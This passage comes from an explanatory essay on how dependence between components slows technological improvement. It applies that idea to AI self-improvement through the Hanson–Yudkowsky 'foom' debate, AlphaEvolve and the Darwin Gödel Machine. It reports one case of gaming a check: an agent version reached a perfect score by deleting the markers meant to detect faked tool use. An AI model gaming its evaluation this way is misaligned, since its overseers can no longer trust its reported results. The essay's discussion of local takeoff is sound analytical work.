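2. Find the d components that it affects.
3. Draw a new random cost for each of them.
4. Keep the new costs if their sum is lower than before. Otherwise, keep the old ones.

The simplest case is a single component, where each attempt at improvement gives a new cost that is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. One attempt in ten will beat a current cost of 0.1, but only one in a hundred will beat 0.01. Each improvement makes the next one harder to find, and after many attempts the cost is roughly proportional to 1 divided by the number of attempts.

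If every attempt changes d costs, their sum has to fall. Once costs are low, the chance of this is proportional to the sum raised to the power d. Halving the costs therefore halves the chance of success when d is 1, but cuts it to an eighth when d is 3. After many attempts t,

cost is proportional to t^(−1/(γd)).

Here γ measures how hard it is to find a cheaper version of a single component. It is 1 if all new costs are equally likely, and higher if low costs are rarer. With γ = 1, the formula gives these results:

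| d | Total attempts needed to halve the cost again | Cost after doubling the attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times as many | 50% |
| 2 | 4 times as many | 71% |
| 3 | 8 times as many | 79% |
| 10 | 1,024 times as many | 93% |

The number of components, n, doesn't appear in the exponent. A technology with 1,000 components eventually improves at the same rate as one with ten if d and γ are the same, although the larger one takes longer to reach that rate.

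In real designs, some components affect many others and some affect few. A component can get cheaper when engineers change either it or a component that affects it, and it improves fastest through whichever of these changes affects the fewest components. For each component, McNerney and colleagues count how many components that change affects, and they use the largest count in place of d. The component with the largest count improves most slowly, so it eventually accounts for most of the cost and becomes a bottleneck.

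Bottlenecks also affect how steadily a system improves. In one simulated design with seven components, the slowest component to improve could do so only through changes to at least four components at once, while the next slowest needed changes to only two. The total cost barely changed for long periods, then dropped sharply when a rare attempt succeeded. In another design, four components were equally slow, and the cost fell much more smoothly because their separate improvements averaged out.

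McNerney and colleagues used some approximations to derive the formula, but it matched the long-run rate in all their simulations. However, the simulated innovators choose at random and learn nothing from earlier attempts, and the researchers acknowledge that an intelligent designer should do better. The model also fixes which components affect one another, whereas engineers can change this.

### Comparing the formula with real technologies

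Industrial cost records often follow the kind of curve that the formula describes. Typically, a product's cost falls to about 80% of its earlier level each time total production doubles. McNerney and colleagues plotted historical data for coal plants, ethanol, solar cells and transistors beside such curves. The fits show that the shape is plausible, but they don't show that connections between components determine how steep it is. The formula gives 80% for d = 3 and γ = 1, but also for independent components with γ = 3. Other researchers have fitted some technologies' progress with a curve based on time instead of the amount produced.

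A better test would count the connections in many technologies and check whether those with more connections improved more slowly. McNerney and colleagues proposed this test but didn't run it. When the paper appeared, co-author Jessika Trancik told MIT News that the team was moving on to this work. In the meantime, she thought the method was most useful for comparing technologies with similar components but different complexity, such as two solar cell designs.

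Basnet and Magee (2017), in *Artifact interactions retard technological improvement*, ran what they describe as the first empirical test. They had improvement rates for 27 technologies, from 3% to 65% a year. Engineers usually map the connections in a product by interviewing its designers. Basnet and Magee found only one such map for a technology whose improvement rate they knew, so they looked for signs of interactions in patents instead.

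Two researchers read 60 patents and noted words that tended to appear where one part of a design caused trouble for another. They chose six words or word roots, including "prevent", "undesirable" and "overcome". They then counted these words in about 100 heavily cited patents for each technology and adjusted for text length. Aircraft and electric power transmission had the highest counts, and CT scanners and superconductors had the lowest.

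Technologies with fewer of these words tended to improve faster. The correlation between the improvement rate and 1 divided by the word count was 0.56, so this measure accounts for about 31% of the variation in improvement rates. In 20 random selections of 14 technologies, the correlation ranged from 0.41 to 0.81, so no single technology was responsible for the result.

The words are a rough measure of interactions, because "prevent" might refer to a fault within a single component, and inventors might write more about problems when a technology is improving slowly. The study tested a modified theory, in which performance grows by a steady percentage each year as new ideas arrive from across science and technology. Its results therefore support the general claim that interactions slow improvement, but not McNerney and colleagues' exact formula.

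Basnet and Magee describe a physical reason, from the engineer Daniel Whitney, to expect components to depend on each other more in some technologies than in others. Whitney compared computer chips with machines that handle a lot of power. A chip processes information at very low power, so its designers can largely isolate one component electrically from the next. In a high-power machine, each component must suit its neighbours for power to transfer efficiently, and heat and other side effects spread between components. Limits on weight and space also push designers to give one component several jobs. Designers can't remove these interactions just by drawing the boundaries between components differently.

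The formula suggests that removing connections, where designers can, brings a large benefit. With γ = 1, reducing d from 3 to 2 means that halving the cost again takes four times as many attempts instead of eight. The economist Koen Frenken told MIT News that companies and governments should therefore spend research money on simplifying existing technologies as well as inventing new ones. *Nature of innovations affecting photovoltaic system costs* notes that predicting the effect of an innovation on several components also requires a model of how they interact, to check that the technology will still work.

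### Dividing a system too finely

Assigning two components to separate teams leaves any dependence between them in place, but each team stops taking the other's component into account. Engineers therefore shouldn't necessarily divide a system into as many small parts as possible.

In *Modularity and Innovation in Complex Systems*, Ethiraj and Levinthal (2004) simulated what happens when designers divide a system incorrectly. Their system had 30 yes-or-no decisions in five natural groups of six. As in the NK model, each decision's contribution was a random number that depended on other decisions. Most interactions were within groups, with a few weak links between groups.

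The simulated designers didn't know the natural groups. They divided the decisions equally among some number of teams. In each round, every team picked one of its decisions at random and reversed it if that raised the average contribution of the team's own decisions. All the teams acted at the same time and ignored their effects on each other.

With five teams, one for each natural group, the average system score reached 0.680 after 100 rounds. (A random design scores about 0.5.) A single team responsible for all 30 decisions reached only 0.663 in that time because it tried one change per round instead of five, but it reached 0.685 after 1,000 rounds. With 30 teams of one decision each, the score barely improved after the tenth round, fluctuating between 0.565 and 0.575.

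The 30 teams kept undoing one another's work. Suppose one team's component works best when both components use the same power supply, and another team's works best when they use different ones. The first team switches to match the second, the second switches away, and the first switches again. Each change helps the team that makes it, but the system never settles. A single team would compare the combined scores and stop at the best design it found.

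Small mistakes in the number of teams did little harm. Results with three or six teams did not differ significantly from those with five, but results with 10, 15 or 30 were significantly worse. Ethiraj and Levinthal conclude that designers who are unsure should make the parts too large rather than too small.

The experiment can't fully separate the effect of having too many teams from the effect of misplaced boundaries. With six teams of five, for example, the first team controls five decisions from the first natural group, while the second controls that group's sixth decision and four from the next group. The small loss in this case suggests that a few misplaced boundaries may be tolerable, but the system was artificial and the links between its groups were weak.

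Small parts have an advantage when firms can copy them from one another. In another version of the simulation, ten firms could replace a part of their design with the matching part from another firm if it scored higher. When firms only copied, dividing the system too finely did less harm than dividing it too coarsely, because copying a large part brought in bad decisions along with good ones. When firms also made their own changes, a system divided into five parts again did best, with a score of 0.718, while systems divided into 15 or 30 parts barely improved on their starting scores. Each firm's own changes disrupted the combinations that made copying useful.

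The simulation shows that dividing a system too finely can stop progress. It leaves out some drawbacks of large teams, such as meetings and the difficulty of understanding a whole system, so it doesn't show how large a real team should be. Ethiraj and Levinthal cite Fleming and Sorenson (2001), who found that intermediate levels of modularity tended to produce the most useful inventions.

They also describe Intel's work on its Itanium chip, which involved as many as 500 engineers and other specialists. Separate groups designed the chip's modules without knowing exactly how they would fit together. When the team first put the modules into one layout, in mid-1996, it found that the chip was far too big to manufacture economically. The modules kept growing as the groups refined them, until Intel switched to a manufacturing process that could make every wire and transistor smaller.

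The engineers then tried to speed up the slowest signals, which limited the speed of the whole chip. Many of their changes upset the timing of signals elsewhere, so other groups had to redesign their modules. A change to one module could affect the work of several hundred people. The groups might have discovered the size problem sooner if they had combined rough versions of their modules earlier. But the case doesn't prove that fewer, larger modules would have worked better, because no single group could have designed the entire chip in detail.

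## Does dependence between components stop an AI from improving itself rapidly?

An AI that redesigned itself would face the same problem as human engineers, because a change to one component might help only after the AI had changed others. This would slow the AI down but wouldn't necessarily prevent rapid improvement, since it might test changes much faster than people can, or find a change that improved most of its components at once.

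Robin Hanson, an economist, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, have argued about self-improving AI since 1998. They disagree most about a local takeoff, or "foom", in which one AI project improves itself so fast that it overtakes the rest of the world. *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) quotes Hanson's description of how this is supposed to happen. A small team finds a powerful new design for its AI system. The redesigned AI soon finds several related improvements, and within days or months it is better at innovating, or at stealing, than everyone else put together.

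The argument involves three separate questions:

- Can an AI, or its developers, improve its parts separately?
- How fast does the whole AI improve?
- Does one project pull ahead of all the others?

Answering "yes" to one of these questions doesn't settle the others. For example, AI could improve extremely fast without any company pulling ahead, if they all sped up at about the same rate. Hanson thinks AI could make the world economy grow much faster than it does now. He mainly objects to the idea that one small project could do this alone.

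### Hanson's case

In September 1998, Yudkowsky described a "seed AI", a program that would improve its own code, on the Extropians mailing list. Hanson (1998) replied in *Re: Human AI to superhuman* that people had been making themselves more capable for a hundred thousand years, and drew three lessons from that history. People try the easy, valuable improvements first, so the remaining ones get harder even as the people looking for them get smarter. Improvement happens across the whole world economy rather than within one creature. And most growth comes from many small improvements, because big, easy ones are very rare. Hanson asked why anyone should expect an isolated AI to find a long series of big, easy ones.

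Two days later, Hanson (1998), in *Singularity: Human AI to superhuman*, suggested a way to test whether most progress in AI came from half a dozen big insights. If it did, someone could write them on one page, and anyone who understood the page would be nearly as good an AI programmer as anyone else, but programmers needed years of reading and experience. He also argued that past breakthroughs had raised the growth rate without causing a sudden jump in the level of what was growing. For example, the number of early modern humans didn't rise a hundredfold within a few years of their appearance.

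In these messages, Hanson didn't discuss whether engineers can judge a module apart from the system around it, so an argument from dependence between components would extend his case. On this argument, if an AI's ability consists of thousands of small pieces that have to suit each other, the AI can't simply collect small improvements. It has to test each one with the rest of itself, and it may get stuck at a local optimum, as in the search models of Kauffman and others.

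Hanson's later writing describes minds as collections of modules. In 2014, he argued that a system that performs well across a wide range of tasks probably needs thousands of good modules. He also argued that to become much better at learning in general, a project would have to become better at hundreds of specific kinds of learning.

He has also suggested how evolution could improve such a mind without getting stuck. His example is a circuit that needs only four logic gates. If it has exactly four, random changes rarely lead to anything useful. If it has 16, there are many ways to do the same job, so some gates can change while the circuit keeps working. A brain with far more tools than any one task requires might be easy to improve for the same reason. This is speculation about brains, but it qualifies the argument from dependence, because spare parts can make a complicated system easier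 to change.

### A perfect storm that didn't come

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects blog posts that Hanson and Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 and a transcript of their 2011 debate. Hanson began the 2008 exchange by imagining a company called UberTool, which owns tools that are useful for improving one another. It keeps the improvements secret and plans to continue until it can dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of success.

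Hanson thought the closest real case was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. The team made a working hypertext system, and in 1968 it showed a thousand computer professionals their first mouse, along with video conferencing and email. Engelbart had understood the most powerful invention of the century earlier than almost anyone, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. The tools hadn't made the team radically more productive, even at improving the tools themselves. Hanson concluded that building useful tools takes thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

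Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's loop was too weak to be a fair comparison. He thought the important factor was how quickly a competitor's output became an input to its own further improvement. A better mouse saves a programmer some time but doesn't change the programmer's brain. An AI that improved its own reasoning would be improving what it uses to find further improvements.

The Engelbart case is good evidence that good tools and a head start aren't enough. It is weaker evidence about a system that can do the research itself, which no one had at the time.

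### A mind like New York City

In the 2011 debate, Hanson compared a mind to New York City. Someone could list the city's design mistakes, such as roads, subways and pipes in the wrong places, then build a better-planned city in the desert and invite everyone to move. Hanson predicted that few would come. New York is valuable because millions of people are there doing particular things, and a better plan can't make up for their absence. He likewise thought a mind's power came mostly from its content (the facts, routines and strategies it contains) and only a little from its architecture (its overall design).

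The comparison explains why Hanson doubts that a new AI with a clever design and little knowledge could quickly overtake the world. In *Debating Yudkowsky*, Hanson (2011) wrote that the main issue is how "chunky" the undiscovered insights into thinking are. If a single insight makes an AI enormously better at finding the next one, a local takeoff is plausible. But if each insight helps a little, thousands of people sharing their results should find them faster than one AI working alone.

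Robin Hanson gave several reasons for expecting insights to be small. Studies of innovation find that most of its value comes from many small improvements. Older AI researchers told him that proposals for new architectures were usually rearrangements of old ones. Recent successes had come mostly from cheaper hardware and from combining many small contributions. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he added that the speed or efficiency of the best locomotive didn't improve perfectly smoothly from about 1800 onwards, but the biggest jumps made up only a small part of the total gain.

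Some of this evidence is weak. A reader complained to Muehlhauser that the studies Hanson's book cites often support its claims less strongly than the book suggests, and Muehlhauser agreed. A city may also be a poor model for a program. People can't move New York's inhabitants to a better-planned site overnight, but an AI might read most of what people have written in a few weeks. Yudkowsky made that point in the debate, saying that an AI with the right design could take much of its content from the internet.

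### One wrong number

Yudkowsky argued that chimpanzees show how much a small difference in design can matter. A chimp's brain has almost the same areas as a human one, but teaching has never turned a chimp into a scientist. He compared this to dialing a phone number, where getting 90% of the digits right doesn't reach the person at all.

This effect can be strong. Suppose a mind can do science only if 100 parts all work, and each works with probability p, independently of the others. The mind then works with probability p^100.

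| Chance that each part works | Chance that all 100 work |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% |
| 99% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 90% |

An AI whose parts improved steadily might therefore seem useless for years and then suddenly become capable. Anyone judging it by its average component score would have little warning.

Hanson accepted the comparison for one kind of AI. He thought engineers might someday scan a human brain and run a model of it on a computer. The model would do nothing useful until it was right, and then it would work about as well as the person. If computers were cheap by then, the first team to succeed could run many copies and might gain a large advantage. He was more doubtful about the chimps. He thought humans pulled ahead because they became good enough at copying one another to accumulate culture, while chimps fell just short. He also pointed out that most animals can't do even simple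 jobs in human society because they won't take orders.

Both explanations involve a threshold, so a small change could have had large effects under either. But if language and culture were a one-time threshold, an AI that has already learned human culture may have no similar jump left to make. Yudkowsky, however, thought one or two more architectural insights might be enough for another jump.

The phone number example also suggests a difficulty for a self-improving AI. If each of its 100 parts has a 99% chance of working, perfecting one part raises the whole mind's chance of working only from 36.6% to 37.0%. An AI that edited its parts one at a time would therefore gain very little from each success, and a mistake that broke one part would stop the whole mind from working unless it had kept a backup. It would gain far more from a change that improved all the parts together, such as a better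 way of learning.

### An AI that can experiment on itself

Yudkowsky's other main reply was that people can't modify their own brains. Nobody can replace a faulty module in a brain. An AI's developers, or the AI itself, could copy the system, change the copy and see whether it worked better.

Yudkowsky (1998) had made a version of this argument in a reply to Hanson under the same subject line. He wrote that evolution had improved human brains from outside, whereas a seed AI would improve itself, so he thought past growth was a poor guide. He expected "breakthroughs and bottlenecks", meaning long periods with little progress and then sudden leaps. In a later message, *Re: Human AI to superhuman*, Yudkowsky (1998) rejected all of Hanson's analogies, including cities, corporations and scientific progress, and named architectural design as the ability that would let an AI take off.

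In *Re: Singularity?*, Yudkowsky (1999) also objected to working on one component at a time. He complained that AI researchers worked on a piece of one problem instead of building a whole mind, because they chose systems a small team could finish in a year. A seed AI would have to understand and improve both the code of its components and the design that connected them. This demand is reasonable if the components depend heavily on one another, because some improvements then require several changes at once.

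An AI with many components would still have a huge number of combinations to test. Speed helps with this. Yudkowsky noted that a laptop's processor ran at about two billion cycles a second, compared with about 200 for a brain cell. A mind running a million times faster than a person would do a year of thinking in 31 seconds. But some experiments take a fixed amount of time however fast the experimenter thinks. Hanson replied that fast, easily modified hardware would be available to every AI team, so it couldn't explain why one of them pulled ahead.

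### How much of the system gets better?

The value of a self-made improvement also depends on how much of the AI's performance comes from the part that improves. Suppose an AI makes one part 50% better. If that part accounts for 5% of its performance, the whole AI improves by

0.05 × 0.50 = 2.5%.

If the part accounts for half of its performance, the AI improves by

0.50 × 0.50 = 25%.

This is Amdahl's argument again, applied to performance instead of time. It assumes that the parts' contributions can be added together, which isn't true in the phone-number case, because every part is necessary.

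A part's share of overall performance matters even more if the improved AI then improves itself again. Suppose that a 1% gain in overall performance allows the AI to make one of its parts 2% better. If the part accounts for 5% of performance, the AI gains another 0.05 × 2 = 0.1%, which allows a further gain of 0.01%, and so on. The original 1% eventually becomes about 1.11%. If the part accounts for half of performance, the AI gains another 0.50 × 2 = 1%, then another 1%, and the gains continue without shrinking.

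More generally, let s be the part's share of performance and c the percentage by which a 1% better AI can improve that part. If s × c is below 1, an initial gain of 1% grows to a total of

1 / (1 − s × c) percent.

The gains continue for as long as s × c is 1 or more. Yudkowsky described self-improvement in much the same way in his first reply to Hanson. In his view, each gain in intelligence either leads to another that keeps the process going or doesn't, so he expected progress to be either very easy or very hard.

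Hanson's point about easy improvements implies that c falls over time if the AI makes the easy changes first. If s is a half, a fall in c from 2 to 1.5 is enough to stop the process after it has turned the initial 1% into 4%. The formula can't settle the argument, because nobody knew the value of c for a real AI or how fast it would fall.

The two men had a similar dispute about computer chips. In a selection of posts from the mailing list by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), Hanson quotes an argument by Yudkowsky that starts with computers taking two years to double in speed. If computers did the research, the next doubling would take them two years of their own time, which is one year for everyone else, and the one after that six months. The total is

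2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years,

by which time speed would be infinite. Hanson objected that chips hadn't improved faster as more people worked on them, and that hiring twice as many researchers next year wouldn't halve the doubling time. Yudkowsky answered that he had meant the example as an illustration of feedback, and that he didn't think it was a realistic forecast.

Dependence changes the result of that example. Suppose the first doubling takes a year of research and a year of building factories, and faster computers speed up only the research. The doublings then take 2 years, 1.5 years, 1.25 years and so on, but never less than one year. Computers would still improve very fast, but the time needed to build factories would prevent an explosion.

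### AlphaGo Zero

In October 2017, Google DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Its predecessor had learned partly from human games, and used one neural network to suggest moves and another to judge positions. AlphaGo Zero used no human games, and one network did both jobs. After three days of training, it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

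Yudkowsky counted this as evidence for his side. People had accumulated knowledge of Go for centuries, and a simpler program played better without any of it. In his view, the difficulty of acquiring that knowledge had not prevented rapid gains in this case.

Hanson replied that programmers already had many simple, general tools that beat people at particular tasks, such as methods for sorting lists, and that AlphaGo Zero added one more. He said most real problems still required complicated combinations of tools, and he saw no reason to think this was the last tool anyone would need, or close to it. Go is also an unusually tidy problem, with exact rules, no hidden information and a clear winner, so a program can play millions of games against itself and score every one.

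When DeepMind merged the two networks into one in its tests, the merged network was slightly worse at predicting professional players' moves, but the program played about 600 Elo points better. A player with that advantage should win about 97% of games against the weaker one. Developers who judged the move predictor only by its accuracy would have rejected the merger.

A single game couldn't show which of the two views is right. Stronger evidence would be systems that got better at many tasks without needing a separate new component for each.

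### General models

Language models with one basic design now translate, write programs, answer questions about law and solve mathematics problems, which developers once treated as jobs for separate systems. Single speech models have similarly combined separate jobs in voice assistants. Better training often improves many of these abilities together, so the model being trained accounts for a large share of the system's performance. Hanson's picture, in which developers must improve thousands of modules one by one, doesn't fit these systems well.

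Hanson's emphasis on content has held up better. In 1998, he and Yudkowsky argued about Doug Lenat, whose program Eurisko had improved some of its own rules of thumb. Lenat had concluded that progress now depended on collecting huge numbers of small pieces of knowledge, and he started a project called Cyc to collect them. Yudkowsky (1998) replied that Cyc had failed at its major goals. Hanson conceded in 2011 that it still didn't learn fast, and wondered if it had too little content or the wrong kind. Language models needed both a general design and a vast body of human knowledge, which they learned by training on text that people had already written, without anyone entering it fact by fact.

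Hanson's forecasts have fared worse than his arguments about content. In 2019, he told AI Impacts that human-level AI was probably at least a century away, and possibly several. He based this partly on experienced researchers' estimates of how far their specialities had come in 20 years. This method works badly if a general system can suddenly take over many specialities, because progress within each one is a poor guide to when that will happen.

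General models have not made every other component unnecessary, since developers still build harnesses around them. Some systems now have fewer separate components, while others have more.

### AlphaEvolve and the 1% gain

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, is a real case of AI improving part of its own development. It uses Gemini language models to propose changes to a computer program, tests each new version automatically, and builds on the ones that score best.

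One of AlphaEvolve's tasks was to speed up a kernel, a small program that carries out a single operation on a chip. This kernel multiplied large matrices, or tables of numbers, during the training of Gemini itself. AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide the matrices into blocks, which made the kernel 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%.

Making the kernel 23% faster cut total training time by only 1% because the kernel accounted for a small share of that time. A kernel that runs 1.23 times as fast needs 1/1.23 = 81% of the time, a saving of 19%. For that to reduce the total by 1%, the kernel must have accounted for about 5% of training time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved only about 5%.

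AlphaEvolve could improve the kernel separately because the kernel has an exact specification. It must return the correct product, so a faster version gives the rest of the training program the same numbers as before and shortens the total training time by however much time it saves. The kernel is therefore even easier to evaluate on its own than a speech or face recogniser. AlphaEvolve also found a better rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres, which recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's computing power.

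These gains are worth a lot of money to a company of Google's size, and some would otherwise have taken engineers weeks or more. But they were modest as self-improvement. If training is 1% faster, the next Gemini may arrive slightly sooner or be slightly better. For the process to keep going, that model must then improve its successor by at least as much. Hundreds of such gains would add up, which is close to what Hanson expected. A new training method that made every part of Gemini more capable would be a different kind of improvement, and much harder to test by measuring how long something takes to run.

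### An agent that rewrites its own code

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues described in 2025, doesn't need to judge its components separately. It is a coding agent that changes its own program, including its tools and the way it organises its work, while the language model that powers it stays the same. It improves as follows:

1. Choose an agent from an archive of earlier versions, favouring those that score well and haven't yet produced many descendants.
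2. Have that agent study a record of its failures and rewrite part of its own code.
3. Run the whole new agent on a set of programming tasks.
4. Add it to the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks in a test based on real software bugs, up from 20% for the original agent. On a second test covering several programming languages, the success rate rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had given themselves better tools for viewing and editing files, and had learned to produce several solutions and choose among them.

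The archive helps the agent escape local optima. Some ancestors of the best agent scored lower than their parents, so a method that kept only improvements would have discarded them. When the researchers removed the archive and always built on the latest version, the agent improved much less.

Testing the whole agent after each change accounts for dependence between its components, but it is slow. A full run took about two weeks, even though the agent saved time by trying each new version on a few tasks first and testing only the promising ones on more. The results also depended on having a reliable score. In a separate experiment, the researchers asked the system to stop agents from pretending to have used their tools. One version got a perfect score by deleting the markers used to detect the pretence.

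The experiment is evidence that an AI can improve itself even when its components depend on each other, but not that this leads to a takeoff. The agent couldn't change its language model, which does most of its reasoning. Once it had found the best tools and habits for that model, it would have needed a better model to improve further.

### Uneven ability at AI research

The most important case for the argument is an AI that can do AI research. It might complete some research tasks without help and fail at others. An example with invented numbers shows how much the failures matter.

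Suppose a team's work consists of research tasks that would each take a person equally long. AI agents complete 25% of them instantly, and people do the rest at their usual speed. The team still has 75% of its work to do, so it can go at most 1/0.75 ≈ 1.3 times as fast. If the agents' success rate doubles to 50%, the limit rises to 2 times. At 90% it would be 10 times, and at 99% it would be 100 times. The limit therefore depends heavily on the last few tasks that still need a person, and it could rise slowly for a long time and then very quickly.

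The agents might also be much better at some jobs than at others. Suppose they succeed at 80% of tasks that involve monitoring training runs and 25% of those that involve writing the code that serves models to users. With their help, a project that spends half its time on each could go at most

1 / (0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.75) = 2.1 times

as fast. If the agents became perfect at monitoring, the limit would rise to 2.7. If they became as good at serving code as they already were at monitoring, it would rise to 5. Uneven ability holds back the whole project even when the agents' average success rate looks high.

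The calculation leaves out factors that could raise or lower the limit. People have to check the agents' work and deal with their failures, and some experiments take days on expensive chips. But cheap agents can try research that nobody would have paid a person to do. If staff choose which tasks to hand over, a success rate measured on those tasks may not apply to the rest of their work.

### Would one project pull ahead?

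Hanson's argument about rivals relies on improvements spreading. In 2008, he listed conditions that keep competitors from getting far ahead of one another, such as leaks of information, shared standards, and companies that need one another's products. He added in 2011 that a programming language with many users improves faster than one with few, because more people find and fix its faults. An AI developed in a basement would have none of these benefits, so it would need some other huge advantage.

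Yudkowsky answered that AI projects mostly wrote their own code instead of trading parts as companies in an economy do. He compared them to species, whose members exchange genes only with each other. Hanson thought this would change as AI became an industry, as had happened with cars. Early inventors built cars that weren't designed for particular roads or filling stations, but the later industry developed parts and standards that fitted together.

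Dependence between components supports one half of Hanson's case and weakens the other. It slows down a project trying to improve itself, but it also makes the project's improvements harder to copy one at a time, because a component adapted to one system may not work in another. If each AI company's components were closely fitted to one another, a company that stole a rival's best component might gain nothing from it. Components with clean interfaces spread most easily, and they are also the easiest for a project to improve on its own.

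Many improvements have spread despite this. The Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent also outperformed the original when the researchers gave it a different language model. Outside programmers released free imitations of AlphaEvolve within weeks of its announcement. Rivals can copy a general idea, such as a new way to train language models, even if they can't use the code. By 2026, speech models from xAI, Google and OpenAI held the top three places on the same test of difficult customer calls. Hanson's expectation that several teams would stay close together has held up fairly well, even during a period when AI improved much faster than he had predicted.

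That record doesn't guarantee that the teams will stay close. Suppose one company is always three months ahead of the next. If AI doubles in some measure of ability every year, the leader's AI is about 1.2 times as capable as its rival's. If it doubles every month, the leader's AI is eight times as capable. Faster progress can therefore widen the gap even if rivals copy everything as quickly as before, and a company that used its best AI only for its own research might give them less to copy.
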